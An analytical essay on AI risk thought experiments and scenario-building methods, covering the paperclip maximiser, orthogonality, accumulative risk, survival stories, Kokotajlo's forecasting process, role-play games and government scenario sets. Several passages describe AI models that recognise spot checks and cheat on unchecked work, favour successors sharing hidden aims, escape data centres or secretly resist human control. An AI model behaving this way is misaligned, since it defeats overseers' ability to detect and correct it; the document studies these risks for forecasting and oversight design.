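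Bostrom argues for line 3 by analogy with friendship. Someone who cares about you does not try to become a person who wants to hurt you, and in the same way a system with any top goal has a reason to keep it. He limits this argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and allows that humans may not have one. Developers do not write such a goal into today's models, so whether line 3 holds for those models is an empirical question, which experiments have begun to address.

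Line 6 has the least support. Bostrom argues that superior planning and new technology would make the first superintelligence very powerful, and "quite possibly" unrivalled. This is reasonable, but it is a guess about a machine nobody has seen.

A scenario's details can also affect its verdict. Replacing paperclips with postage stamps makes no difference, so the paperclips are incidental, like the leather of Newton's bucket. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, discusses the case alongside an older one attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. The verdict stays the same with this goal too, at least until the machine has its proof.

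The conclusion that the machine would destroy humanity is less secure if its goal is to make exactly a thousand paperclips. It would not need a whole planet of raw material, although it might keep building instruments to check its count. The conclusion also weakens if the machine gives even modest weight to human welfare, because it then has a reason to leave people some room. And if the machine is only as clever as an ordinary engineer, people would unplug it. The conclusion therefore depends on the words "as many as possible", "sole" and "superintelligence". Anyone who applies the example to a real system has to show that the system resembles the machine in those three respects.

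### Why a brilliant machine might still want paperclips

Many people first think that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity wouldn't waste the planet on paperclips, because it would see that the goal was stupid, or at least that its makers had meant something else.

The objection is that a superintelligence would work out that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom's own paper partly supports this. He argues that if reasoning can answer ethical questions, a superintelligence would answer them better than people do.

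The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a good con man understands his victim's wishes. The paperclip machine could likewise predict every objection its designers would raise and pass an exam in moral philosophy without changing its goal. Calling the machine stupid also judges it by goals it doesn't have, since stopping would be the stupid choice given its own goal.

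The success of this reply depends on whether someone can fully grasp that an act is wrong and feel no pull against doing it, which philosophers debated long before computers. People who think that impossible will reject the combination of lines 1 and 2. A subtler objection is that "intelligence", the broad ability that lets a machine outwit all of humanity, may include the ability to question its own goals. If it does, one cannot assume intelligence in line 6 and ignore it in line 2. A defender can use the friendship analogy to answer that a machine questioning its goal can judge the result only by its present goals. That answer works well for a machine with one clear goal, but less well for one with a muddle of competing drives, which may change as the machine reflects.

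Even if the orthogonality thesis is correct, it establishes only that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. It gives no reason to expect one, because that depends on what causes the machine's goals. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) observe that AI systems do not form goals at random. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and because companies are often in conflict, the three philosophers expect such systems to end up in conflict with people. Whether or not they are right, line 8 needs this kind of reasoning.

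### How readers changed the example

In popular retellings, somebody orders the machine to make paperclips and it obeys too well, so the moral is that people should be careful what they ask for. Kasirzadeh's summary is similar, with a machine that "is given" a seemingly innocuous goal. Bostrom's paper never mentions such an order. He calls the goal arbitrary and blames a mistake in the design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated the paperclip example to block the popular reading, in which developers tell a machine to make paperclips. In his version, the developers aim for some other goal, but the process that builds the machine leaves it with one that looks meaningless from outside, such as filling space with tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. LessWrong renamed its entry on the subject after "squiggles" because nobody would ask a machine to make them.

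The two versions call for different remedies. Writing better orders helps if the danger lies in the order, but even a perfect order does not help if the danger lies in training, because the machine never acquires the goal that the order describes. The invented company is an example of the second version, since its models acquired aims that nobody requested.

Yudkowsky's restatement is clearer, but it differs from what Bostrom wrote. In 2003 Bostrom expected designers to specify a machine's motives, so "a big mistake in designing its goal system" fits a badly written goal at least as well as a training process that goes wrong. The example left open how the machine got its goal, because the original point did not depend on it. Readers filled the gap with the most familiar story, the wish that is granted too literally. An author can prevent this by adding a sentence on where the goal came from,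 even if the argument does not need it.

### Many small harms instead of one machine

The paperclip case can also lead readers to assume that an AI catastrophe must have a single culprit and a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

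Kasirzadeh illustrates it with "the perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, AI propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot coordinate a response because they no longer trust each other and their own citizens don't trust them much either. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

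Harm spreads differently in MISTER than in the paperclip case, where a superintelligence reaches every system at once and grows stronger with each gain. In MISTER, many separate AI systems each damage one part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others worse. The scenario doesn't require any machine to have a goal, so the argument about orthogonality is irrelevant to it.

MISTER has two defects as a counterexample to the decisive view. First, Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the story's attack on the power grids of three continents is large enough that it might ruin a healthy one too. Second, the story stops at a "potential for irreversible collapse". Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations fell without humanity ending by pointing out that today's world is far more interconnected. Interconnection explains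 why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody could ever rebuild.

A simpler version tests the claim better. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units. Each year, small AI harms reduce that capacity by 8 units and repairs restore 5. After ten years it can absorb only 70, so a shock of 75 that it would have survived at the start now makes it collapse. No single year's harm was serious, which is Kasirzadeh's point. If repairs instead restore 8 units a year, the capacity stays at 100 and the same shock does no lasting damage.

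The conclusion therefore depends on whether repair keeps pace with harm. The refrigerators and digital currencies in MISTER obscure that question, although someone could try to answer it by measurement. Kasirzadeh recommends this kind of monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing data, as financial regulators do.

### Asking how humanity would survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then imagine that humanity is still around thousands of years from now and ask which premise failed. They find four main answers, which they call survival stories.

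| Survival story | Premise that fails | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | The science is too hard | Talent, money and recent progress suggest otherwise |
| Cultural plateau | AI becomes extremely powerful | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI destroys humanity | The systems' goals give them no reason to | Competition for resources and control gives them reasons |
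| Oversight | Powerful AI destroys humanity | People detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up |

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and then ask what might go wrong. If the order is reversed, an optimist has to say what prevents the catastrophe instead of just calling it speculative, and that answer may be speculative too. A person who trusts in a ban and a person who trusts in alignment may both feel safe, but they rely on different things and should support different policies. Cappelen and colleagues also calculate a probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails.

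Even after the reversal, a sceptic can fairly answer that the two premises need support before anyone has to explain how to avoid their conclusion. The list of stories may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed one in which friendly AI systems restrain hostile ones, and Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, accepted it as a fifth story. They agreed that their estimate is in principle an upper bound, but doubted that it is far too high.

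The time horizon affects the conclusion more than any other setting. If oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 percent over 50 years and 95 percent over 3,000. A reader who finds the case against oversight convincing should check whether it is still convincing over the next 50 years, the period that people alive today can do much to influence.

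In a thought experiment from the same paper, an AI system in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety device stops it. Because nothing happens, nobody restricts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The case tests whether preventing an accident is always good for survival, and it shows only that an exception is possible.

But it relies on a premise that the story doesn't state, that losing the city would have led to a lasting ban. Cappelen and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and are not banned. They add that preventing a particular accident may still be right, and that they favour making political use of accidents, not causing them.

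### A procedure, worked on the invented company

These cases suggest a way of working:

1. State the claim in one sentence that could be false.
2. Stipulate the least that the claim needs, and list separately whatever needs evidence.
3. Change one feature at a time, including those that seem to be mere decoration.
4. See whether the verdict survives each change, and if it doesn't, narrow the claim.

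In the example of the company that checks one in every hundred of its model's results, the claim is that a clean record is no evidence about the unchecked results. The stipulations are that the model always recognises a check, and that the company is trying to distinguish an honest model from one that spoils one in twenty of the results it believes nobody will check. The table gives the chance that the cheating model passes all 100 checks. An honest model always passes, so the closer this chance is to 100 percent, the weaker a clean record is as evidence of honesty.

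| Setting | Chance that the cheat passes |
|---|---|
| Original case | 100% |
| Company checks one result in ten | 100% |
| Model recognises only nine checks in ten | 61% |
| Model cannot recognise checks | 0.6% |
| Model cannot recognise checks, and reviewers miss half of the spoiled results | 8% |
| Model cannot recognise checks, and it spoils only one result in a thousand | 90% |

The conclusion depends on the model's ability to recognise a check, not on the share of results that the company checks. While the model has that ability, a worried manager who checks ten times as many results spends a lot of money and learns nothing. Without it, a hundred clean results would be strong evidence that the model doesn't cheat this often. The last row shows that they would still be poor evidence against rare cheating, and one spoiled result in a thousand may be enough to do harm if it is on the test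 that decides which model comes next.

So the original claim was too broad. A clean record is some evidence that the model is not cheating, provided that the model cannot tell which results will be checked, the reviewers can recognise a bad result, and any cheating would be frequent. The company can keep the model from knowing which results will be checked by choosing them only after the model has handed in its work. It can measure how well the reviewers recognise bad results by planting errors and counting how many they find. It cannot control how often the model cheats, so it should check every result used to choose the next model.

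## Writing one detailed path forward from the present

A story that sets out future events date by date has to supply most of the details a thought experiment leaves out, such as how far behind a rival company is and what the government does about it in a given month. Kokotajlo has written two such stories, one alone in 2021 and the other with a team for *AI 2027*, and has described how he wrote them in enough detail for others to follow the same process.

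### One year at a time

Kokotajlo probably began *What 2026 Looks Like* as a couple of hours' work at the AI Impacts vignettes workshop. He told jasmi.news that turning it into a finished post took roughly two months at half-time. His method comes down to five steps:

1. Take existing trends as the skeleton. For the falling cost of training a model, he used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and sped it up by about half.
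2. Write what happens in the first year, including how people react to the new technology.
3. Treat that year as fact and write the next one.
4. At each event, ask what would really happen. If nothing convincing comes to mind, put in the least implausible event and move on.
5. Post the draft and correct it when readers object.

The third step gives the story its causes. In the story's 2025, AI systems learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In its 2026, companies use the same technique to build personal assistants that finally work. If the technique is only good for board games, the assistants lose their explanation too. (AI did beat people at Diplomacy, in late 2022 according to *Introducing AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo noted that the method generalised less than he had expected.)

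Readers' corrections can be mundane. In Kokotajlo's scenario, most Americans get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit by 2024. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that plenty of people over 40 still watch television, and he added a note saying so.

He meant to continue the story until it reached utopia, extinction or something equally final. AI systems take over in his draft of 2027, but he found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the first five years without it and never finished the rest. He later suspected that many readers who expected nothing so dramatic for twenty years had found the story reasonable without noticing that it stopped a year short of a takeover. An author who stops early should at least say where the draft was heading.

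### Five people and a second draft

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. This takes a lot of work, but what a writer discovers late in a story often changes what people would have done early on. If companies that fall behind in 2027 will want regulation, some of them should be hiring lobbyists in 2026, and a writer who only patches the first draft is likely to miss that.

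| | *What 2026 Looks Like* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2021 | April 2025 |
| Length of each period | One year | About half a year at first, single months by 2027 |
| Authors' time | One person, half-time for two months | Five people, full-time for more than half a year |
| Comments | From forum readers, after posting | From over 100 people, mostly before publication |
| Tabletop exercises | None reported | About 25 |
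| Ending | Stops before the takeover | Two endings |

One took about one person-month of work and the other at least thirty. Elsewhere in the same interview, Kokotajlo says the larger effort took five people a full year, which would be sixty person-months.

For the first couple of months, the team was only Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024, and the largest round of comments came at the end of that month. The team spent the next couple of months working through them while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

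Leaving the style until last makes sense. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, lists the need to entertain among the reasons fiction is a poor guide to AI, along with the pressure to give every AI a robot body and the fact that nobody holds novelists to account for their predictions. A team that settles the events before it polishes the prose is less tempted to add events just because they are exciting. Some temptation remains, though, and a rewrite can still make a weak step seem convincing.

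Expert comments help less when the experts don't know either. The team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, and nobody knew. They picked JD Vance as a best guess, and Kokotajlo warns readers not to make much of it. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill SB 1047 becoming law. The bill failed, and the published story has essentially no meaningful AI regulation.

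The team wrote the main story without an intended ending, then added a second branch, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. Because the team partly fixed the hopeful ending in advance, it deserves extra suspicion, as any such ending does.

### What role-play adds

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people play governments, companies or AI systems as events unfold. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team's version lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts at April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that moment because it is the last one that they consider anything close to a robust prediction. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. Most sessions end with superintelligence,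 every session has included cyberattacks, and a few have escalated to a world war.

When the draft reached 2027, the team stopped writing and ran games. They considered using the events of one game as the plot, but instead wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games.

The lie detectors that led to a coup came from one of these games. With both countries' entire leadership questioned under them every day, a government could break a treaty only if its own chain of command didn't notice. Kokotajlo recalls that the team wasn't thinking about this until it came up in a game.

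Some evidence suggests that playing a role works better than imagining it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. Both experts and novices predicted very poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other person's position, but groups that took on the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This evidence is indirect for AI, because those conflicts had known outcomes and a race to superintelligence does not.

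Role-play also solves the problem of writing characters who don't know what the author knows. In the invented case, the author knows that the company's models are favouring successors that share their aims, so it is hard to write a manager who doesn't half suspect it. Three people could instead play the manager, the rival and the models, with the models' player acting in secret. The manager would have a good test report and a competitor about to release. If she cuts the checks to one in a hundred, the author learns that a sensible person might do it, and can write that decision without making the manager foolish.

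Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening. The rule makes sense because a history with no surprises is unlikely, yet a lone writer who always picks the most likely action will write one every time. If four teams each take two actions per turn for five turns, they take 40 actions. If each action independently has a 10 percent chance of being a surprise, the chance of a history with no surprises is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent.

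Games take a lot of work and suit some questions better than others. Avin and colleagues recommend them when the outcome depends on several parties in conflict, when nobody has a full list of the options, and when large changes are likely. For a story about the price of computer chips over the next two years, a spreadsheet is more useful than an afternoon game with eight people.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

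Avin and colleagues developed their role-play into a structured game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, and nearly all included someone working in or training for AI development or governance.

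There are four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. A turn goes like this:

1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything it likes, and divides its research effort over a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. It can keep either choice secret.
3. The teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator works out the results, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world.

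A team that reaches the most advanced AI then rolls to find out whether its system is safe.

The facilitators saw the same storylines again and again. Several of them look less surprising beside the rules of the game:

| Recurring storyline | Rule that may help produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments, whose policies come late | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
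| The side that is losing the race attacks the leader | Teams have victory conditions, and points for military and cyber power to spend |
| Somebody secretly breaks a treaty to slow down AI | The facilitator privately asks each party whether it will comply or defect |
| The world splits into an American and a Chinese bloc | Those two countries supply all the teams |

The storylines may still be realistic, because the designers chose rules they thought matched the world. But an author can't use the rate of treaty violations across 43 games as the probability that a real treaty fails. Players also risk nothing by defecting, while a real president would have to live with the consequences of breaking a treaty.

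The record has other weaknesses, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators whose memories make up the data helped design the game, judged the players' actions, and co-wrote the paper. They shared lessons as they went, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled out a written form for only 17 of the games. Many players came from communities already worried about AI.

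For anyone writing about AI risk, the games' most serious limitation is the final dice roll. Players can improve their odds by investing in safety research, but the facilitators set those odds. The games can therefore show how people might behave while developing a potentially dangerous machine, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would be dangerous.

Some smaller observations depend less on the game's rules, and an author could use them as plot. Governments that take strong action on AI safety early sometimes lose interest a few turns later. Companies near the finish tend to ignore safety until the very end, then try to get governments to pay for it. Taiwan comes up often but seldom decides the outcome. In an earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues found that players with too many research options often picked one at random or took the first that seemed good enough.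 They thought real laboratories might do the same if AI sped up research.

### Period, detail, names and branches

A period should be about as long as it takes for something important to change and for somebody to respond. A year was reasonable for chatbots in 2022. It would be too long for the invented company, whose models are designing experiments in March and can no longer be corrected in October. A writer working in years would skip the two weeks in July when the staff could have caught the problem. Short periods take more work to write, so it makes sense to shorten them only when events speed up, as *AI 2027* does.

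Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until an intelligence explosion because he couldn't produce a consistent version himself. Kokotajlo also complains that Paul Christiano's takeover stories have no dates, durations or numbers. Numbers are useful because they have to be consistent with each other. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. An author who gives that figure also has to say who built the data centres.

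A detail deserves more care if the story's conclusion would change without it. The name of the president in 2029 probably doesn't matter that much, at least if the other candidate would have faced the same pressures, but the gap between the leading company and its rivals probably does. *AI 2027* puts the rivals 3 to 9 months behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two strong competitors only one month behind, because by the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. That change was enough to require a new story.

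*What 2026 Looks Like* uses the names of real companies. *AI 2027* includes a real vice president but invents a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling anybody out. Real companies have known budgets, habits and personalities, which makes lazy plotting easier to catch. But readers may argue about whether a particular chief executive would really do what the scenario describes, and the scenario comes close to accusing a real firm of something it hasn't done. A fictional company avoids both problems but is harder to check later, because no real firm's record can show what OpenBrain would have done.

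Three yes-or-no branch points give eight endings, and *AI 2027* took at least thirty person-months with only two endings. It takes less work to finish one path first, as that team did, and then go back to a decision that could plausibly have gone either way and that changes what follows. For the invented company, that decision would be the managers' choice in July between investigating the odd test results and releasing on time. Both versions would share everything before July, so two readers who disagree about the ending would at least agree about the first four months.

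An author can also branch off from someone else's scenario. Kokotajlo encourages people to accept *AI 2027* up to the point where they stop believing it, then write their own continuation from there, so they don't have to redo the research behind the earlier part.

### The objection that the story will be wrong

Many researchers avoid concrete stories because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and staying vague is safer. A detailed story takes months to write, and then someone with the right background finds the mistake in an afternoon.

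Kokotajlo agrees that the probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small. If a story makes 30 independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 30 are true is about 0.1 percent. But on average 24 of them will be true, and a reader who knew 24 true things about the next few years would be well informed. An abstract account makes fewer errors mostly because it makes fewer claims.

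But the claims in a forward story aren't independent, which makes the objection stronger. Each period takes the earlier ones as given, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the rivals turn out to be one month behind instead of six, the 24 true claims may all come before the part that matters. Care can't fully fix this, which is a good reason to trust the first year of such a story more than the third.

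Kokotajlo also responds by challenging anyone who holds the errors in *What 2026 Looks Like* against his judgement to produce a story they wrote in 2021 that is as detailed as his and more accurate. This is a fair test of who is the better forecaster, but it is less fair as a reply to criticism, because a person can see that one step is wrong without having a better story to offer.

The best argument for writing concrete stories is that it raises questions people miss when they think in the abstract. Going year by year, Kokotajlo had to ask what happens once everybody talks to chatbots. People would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, so companies would have to decide on the answers. The companies might train them to give dull official replies, and customers would demand more personality. He says he would not have thought about any of this otherwise. The lie detectors and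 trailing companies' interest in regulation came up in the same way.

A question like that is useful even if the events in the story never happen. But the evidence for this benefit is thin, because it consists of the authors' own recollections of what they learned, with no comparison to people who spent the same months thinking about AI without writing a story. Five capable people would probably notice something new after working on anything for half a year.

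Few people have taken up the method. The team offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo says the contest drew only about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one, life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline. He praises Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*, which goes period by period and covers politics and ordinary life as well as the technology. He would most like optimists at AI companies to write scenarios with at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027* and to explain how the systems come to have the right aims.

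A useful attempt can be much smaller. In sessions that Kokotajlo helped run, people wrote for three hours and then spent an hour reading each other's work, which the organisers had taped to a wall in order of how fast events moved. If two people date the events in their stories, they can find where the stories diverge and later see who was right.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop: Materials and Learnings* (2024) describes a more systematic way to compare expectations. Each participant wrote a story in five stages, ending with superintelligence, and then discussed it in a group of three. For each stage, the others said what they would expect if the story had come true up to that point, including how likely humanity was to lose power.

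Asking a reader to estimate the risk after each event shows which events in a story persuade them most. Suppose a colleague reads that the models start designing experiments in March and puts the chance that the company loses control at 10 percent. The estimate rises to 15 percent when the models take over the tests in June, then to 60 percent when nobody runs the old human-written tests in July. The author should spend the next revision on the July step, because it raises the estimate most.

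## Building a set of contrasting futures

A single story with dated events commits its author to one guess on every important question. Governments planning for AI therefore tend to prefer a set of shorter scenarios that give different answers to the questions nobody can settle yet.

Scenario designers start with critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. They give each factor a few possible values, list every combination, discard those that make no sense, and write up a handful of the rest. Futurists call the combining and discarding morphological analysis.

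Suppose the invented company wants to know whether to keep a team of humans who can retrain its models without the models' help. It doesn't know whether the models have the intended aims, whether they are concealing their aims, or whether the rival is close behind. Three yes-or-no factors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. One pair of values doesn't fit together, because models with the intended aims have nothing to conceal. Ruling out that pair removes two combinations, one with a close rival and one with a distant rival, and leaves six. The company might write up these three:

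| Models' aims | Concealed? | Rival | Value of the retraining team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | Yes | Far behind | High, but only if somebody finds a reason to use it |
| Unintended | No | Close | High, because the staff can see the problem and have little time |
| Intended | No | Close | None, and it costs money that the rival isn't spending |

The third future is dull, but it is the only one of the three in which the team is a waste. The company is deciding whether to have the team, so the team is not one of the factors.

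### From 32 combinations to five

The best-documented example for AI is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office, which advises the British government, developed the scenarios quickly in 2023 to feed into that November's AI Safety Summit, with input from more than 70 experts. It worked as follows:

1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and clustered them into five: the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the geopolitical context.
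2. For each of the five, it described two plausible extremes for 2030. Low capability, for example, meant gradual improvement under human oversight, while high capability meant an early AGI that could set its own goals.
3. It tested every extreme against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This cut the 32 possible combinations to 13.
4. Experts voted on the 13, and the team kept five that were diverse and interesting enough.
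5. The team wrote a full narrative for each, with scores from 1 to 5 in place of the two extremes.

The office concedes that two values per factor is unrealistic, but says it needed the simplification to get down to a manageable number.

The third step takes less work than it seems to. Five axes with two values each make ten pairs of axes, and each pair of axes has four pairs of values, so there are 40 checks. Ruling out one pair of values removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can be set in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The removals can overlap. If high capability cannot go with open access or with good safety, the two rules together remove 12 combinations instead of 16, because four combinations break both.

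Reducing 32 futures to exactly 13 by ruling out pairs of values takes at least four rules. Four are enough if they form a chain in which each rule shares a value with the next. So as few as four judgments about what cannot happen together could determine which futures the experts vote on.

Checking pairs saves far more work on a larger grid. Six axes with five levels each would give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values to check, and each pair ruled out would remove 625 combinations.

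A team using this method has to distinguish incoherent scenarios from merely unusual ones. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, since the most powerful models need the money and chips of large firms. Yet one of the final five scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, has the maximum score for both capability and openness. If the team had removed every scenario that didn't fit the expected pattern, the remaining futures would have been too similar to be useful.

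### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, written with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. Four of the five scenarios have a close predecessor in the previous edition. The table gives the old score and then the new one.

| 2026 scenario (closest earlier one) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Global cooperation |
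|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

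(The scores are rough. An annex to the new edition gives Slow Burn 2 for access, while its narrative gives 3.)

The team made job losses a sixth axis because reviewers thought the old axis combined how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. For balance, the team also added Augmented Growth, a more hopeful future in which AI can do most remote work but humans stay involved and the economy booms. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes went into Take-Off, where an AI system has secretly acquired aims of resisting human control. The scale also moved, and a score of 1 for capability in 2030 still means systems much more capable than those of mid-2026.

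Both editions leave out any new policy by the British government, for the same reason that the invented company leaves out its retraining team. If a scenario contained a new law on AI, a department could not use it to compare what happens with and without that law. This makes every future in the set unrealistic in one respect, because it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030, as the first edition acknowledges.

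The rule is also difficult to follow. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, have agreed on shared safety standards. It is hard to see how that could happen without the British government acting.

Neither edition assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation will not resolve the uncertainty. The five scenarios are also not mutually exclusive. The real future may combine several, or begin as one and turn into another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent.

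### Larger grids

The number of factors a set needs depends on its use. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI strategy, calls these factors strategic parameters, meaning features of the world that largely determine which responses to advanced AI are necessary or workable. It says there is no one correct set of them. One actor may be able to change a feature that another has to accept. For example, the invented company has to accept its rival's speed, but a regulator could limit it.

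The group puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at about four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit, with 486 combinations, when they studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law in different AI futures. They considered the factors one at a time instead, which leaves out the effects of combining them. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, the earlier date might be better, and an analyst who looks at dates and difficulty separately would miss this.

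Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew their five futures from a larger grid. They started with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question with a definition. For instance, the answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster.

The Centre wanted factors that affect major decisions and don't simply follow from one another. It left out job losses as a factor because they depend largely on how autonomous the systems are. In 2026, the British team gave job losses their own axis. Both choices are defensible, since an employment ministry needs scenarios with different levels of job loss and someone drafting an arms-control treaty mostly doesn't.

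Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The Centre checked groups of three answers as well as pairs, because three answers can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. For example, it assumed that one developer could be a year ahead of everyone else while the United States was less than a year ahead of China only under an international agreement on AI. It therefore ruled out any combination with both of those leads and no agreement. Ruling out a group of three answers removes 64 of the 512 combinations.

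The remaining steps depended on judgment. The staff grouped what was left into ten storylines, about as many as they thought readers could handle. Twenty outside experts then criticised the drafts. The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

In the Plateau scenario, progress is slowing in early 2027 when the leading company bets on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as was used for any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors pull out, but by 2029 cheap, modestly capable AI is part of daily life. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders break that model's safeguards in December, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

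The endings drew on reviewers' suggestions as well as the grid. The Centre first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, and the Centre kept both versions.

### Letting a survey choose the futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to rely less on the judgment of one small group. They divided the problem into 14 dimensions, such as how quickly AI advances and which region leads, with three or four possible conditions for each. That gives 15,116,544 combinations. (They count 47 conditions, though the multiplication they print uses 46.)

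They then asked AI researchers, risk analysts and others to rate each condition separately, and received 42 sets of ratings for impact and 79 for likelihood. They removed inconsistent pairs of conditions and averaged the ratings within each remaining pair. An algorithm that groups similar numbers then sorted the pairs into four clusters, each of which became a scenario. The mildest is Balancing Act, in which countries turn inward and AI advances slowly, and the most severe is Emergence, in which AI capability jumps suddenly during an arms race.

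Averaging is the weak step, because an average of separate ratings cannot show whether two conditions fit together, which is the main thing morphological analysis is supposed to establish. Respondents gave an AI arms race a likelihood of 0.67 and strong international governance 0.43, so the average for the two together is 0.55. But the likelihood of both happening cannot be higher than 0.43, the likelihood of the less likely one. It is probably much lower, since strong governance is meant to prevent arms races.

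Grouping by score also tended to put the most alarming answers to unrelated questions in the same story, because the algorithm put high ratings with other high ratings. Emergence, for example, takes place in a non-Western country, although respondents rated the United States or Europe the likeliest region, at 0.78 against 0.54 for Asia-Pacific. But they rated the impact of Asia-Pacific leadership much higher, at 0.66 against 0.20.

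Convergence Analysis objects more broadly that the four scenarios are only as reliable a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. The scenarios have already aged, since only Emergence has advanced AI arriving before 2042, whereas in the British Take-Off scenario AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that experts have a poor record on such questions, but answer that they wanted to map the breadth of plausible futures rather than predict one, and that drawing respondents from many fields partly made up for this weakness.

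| | Factors | Combinations | How the makers reduced them | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
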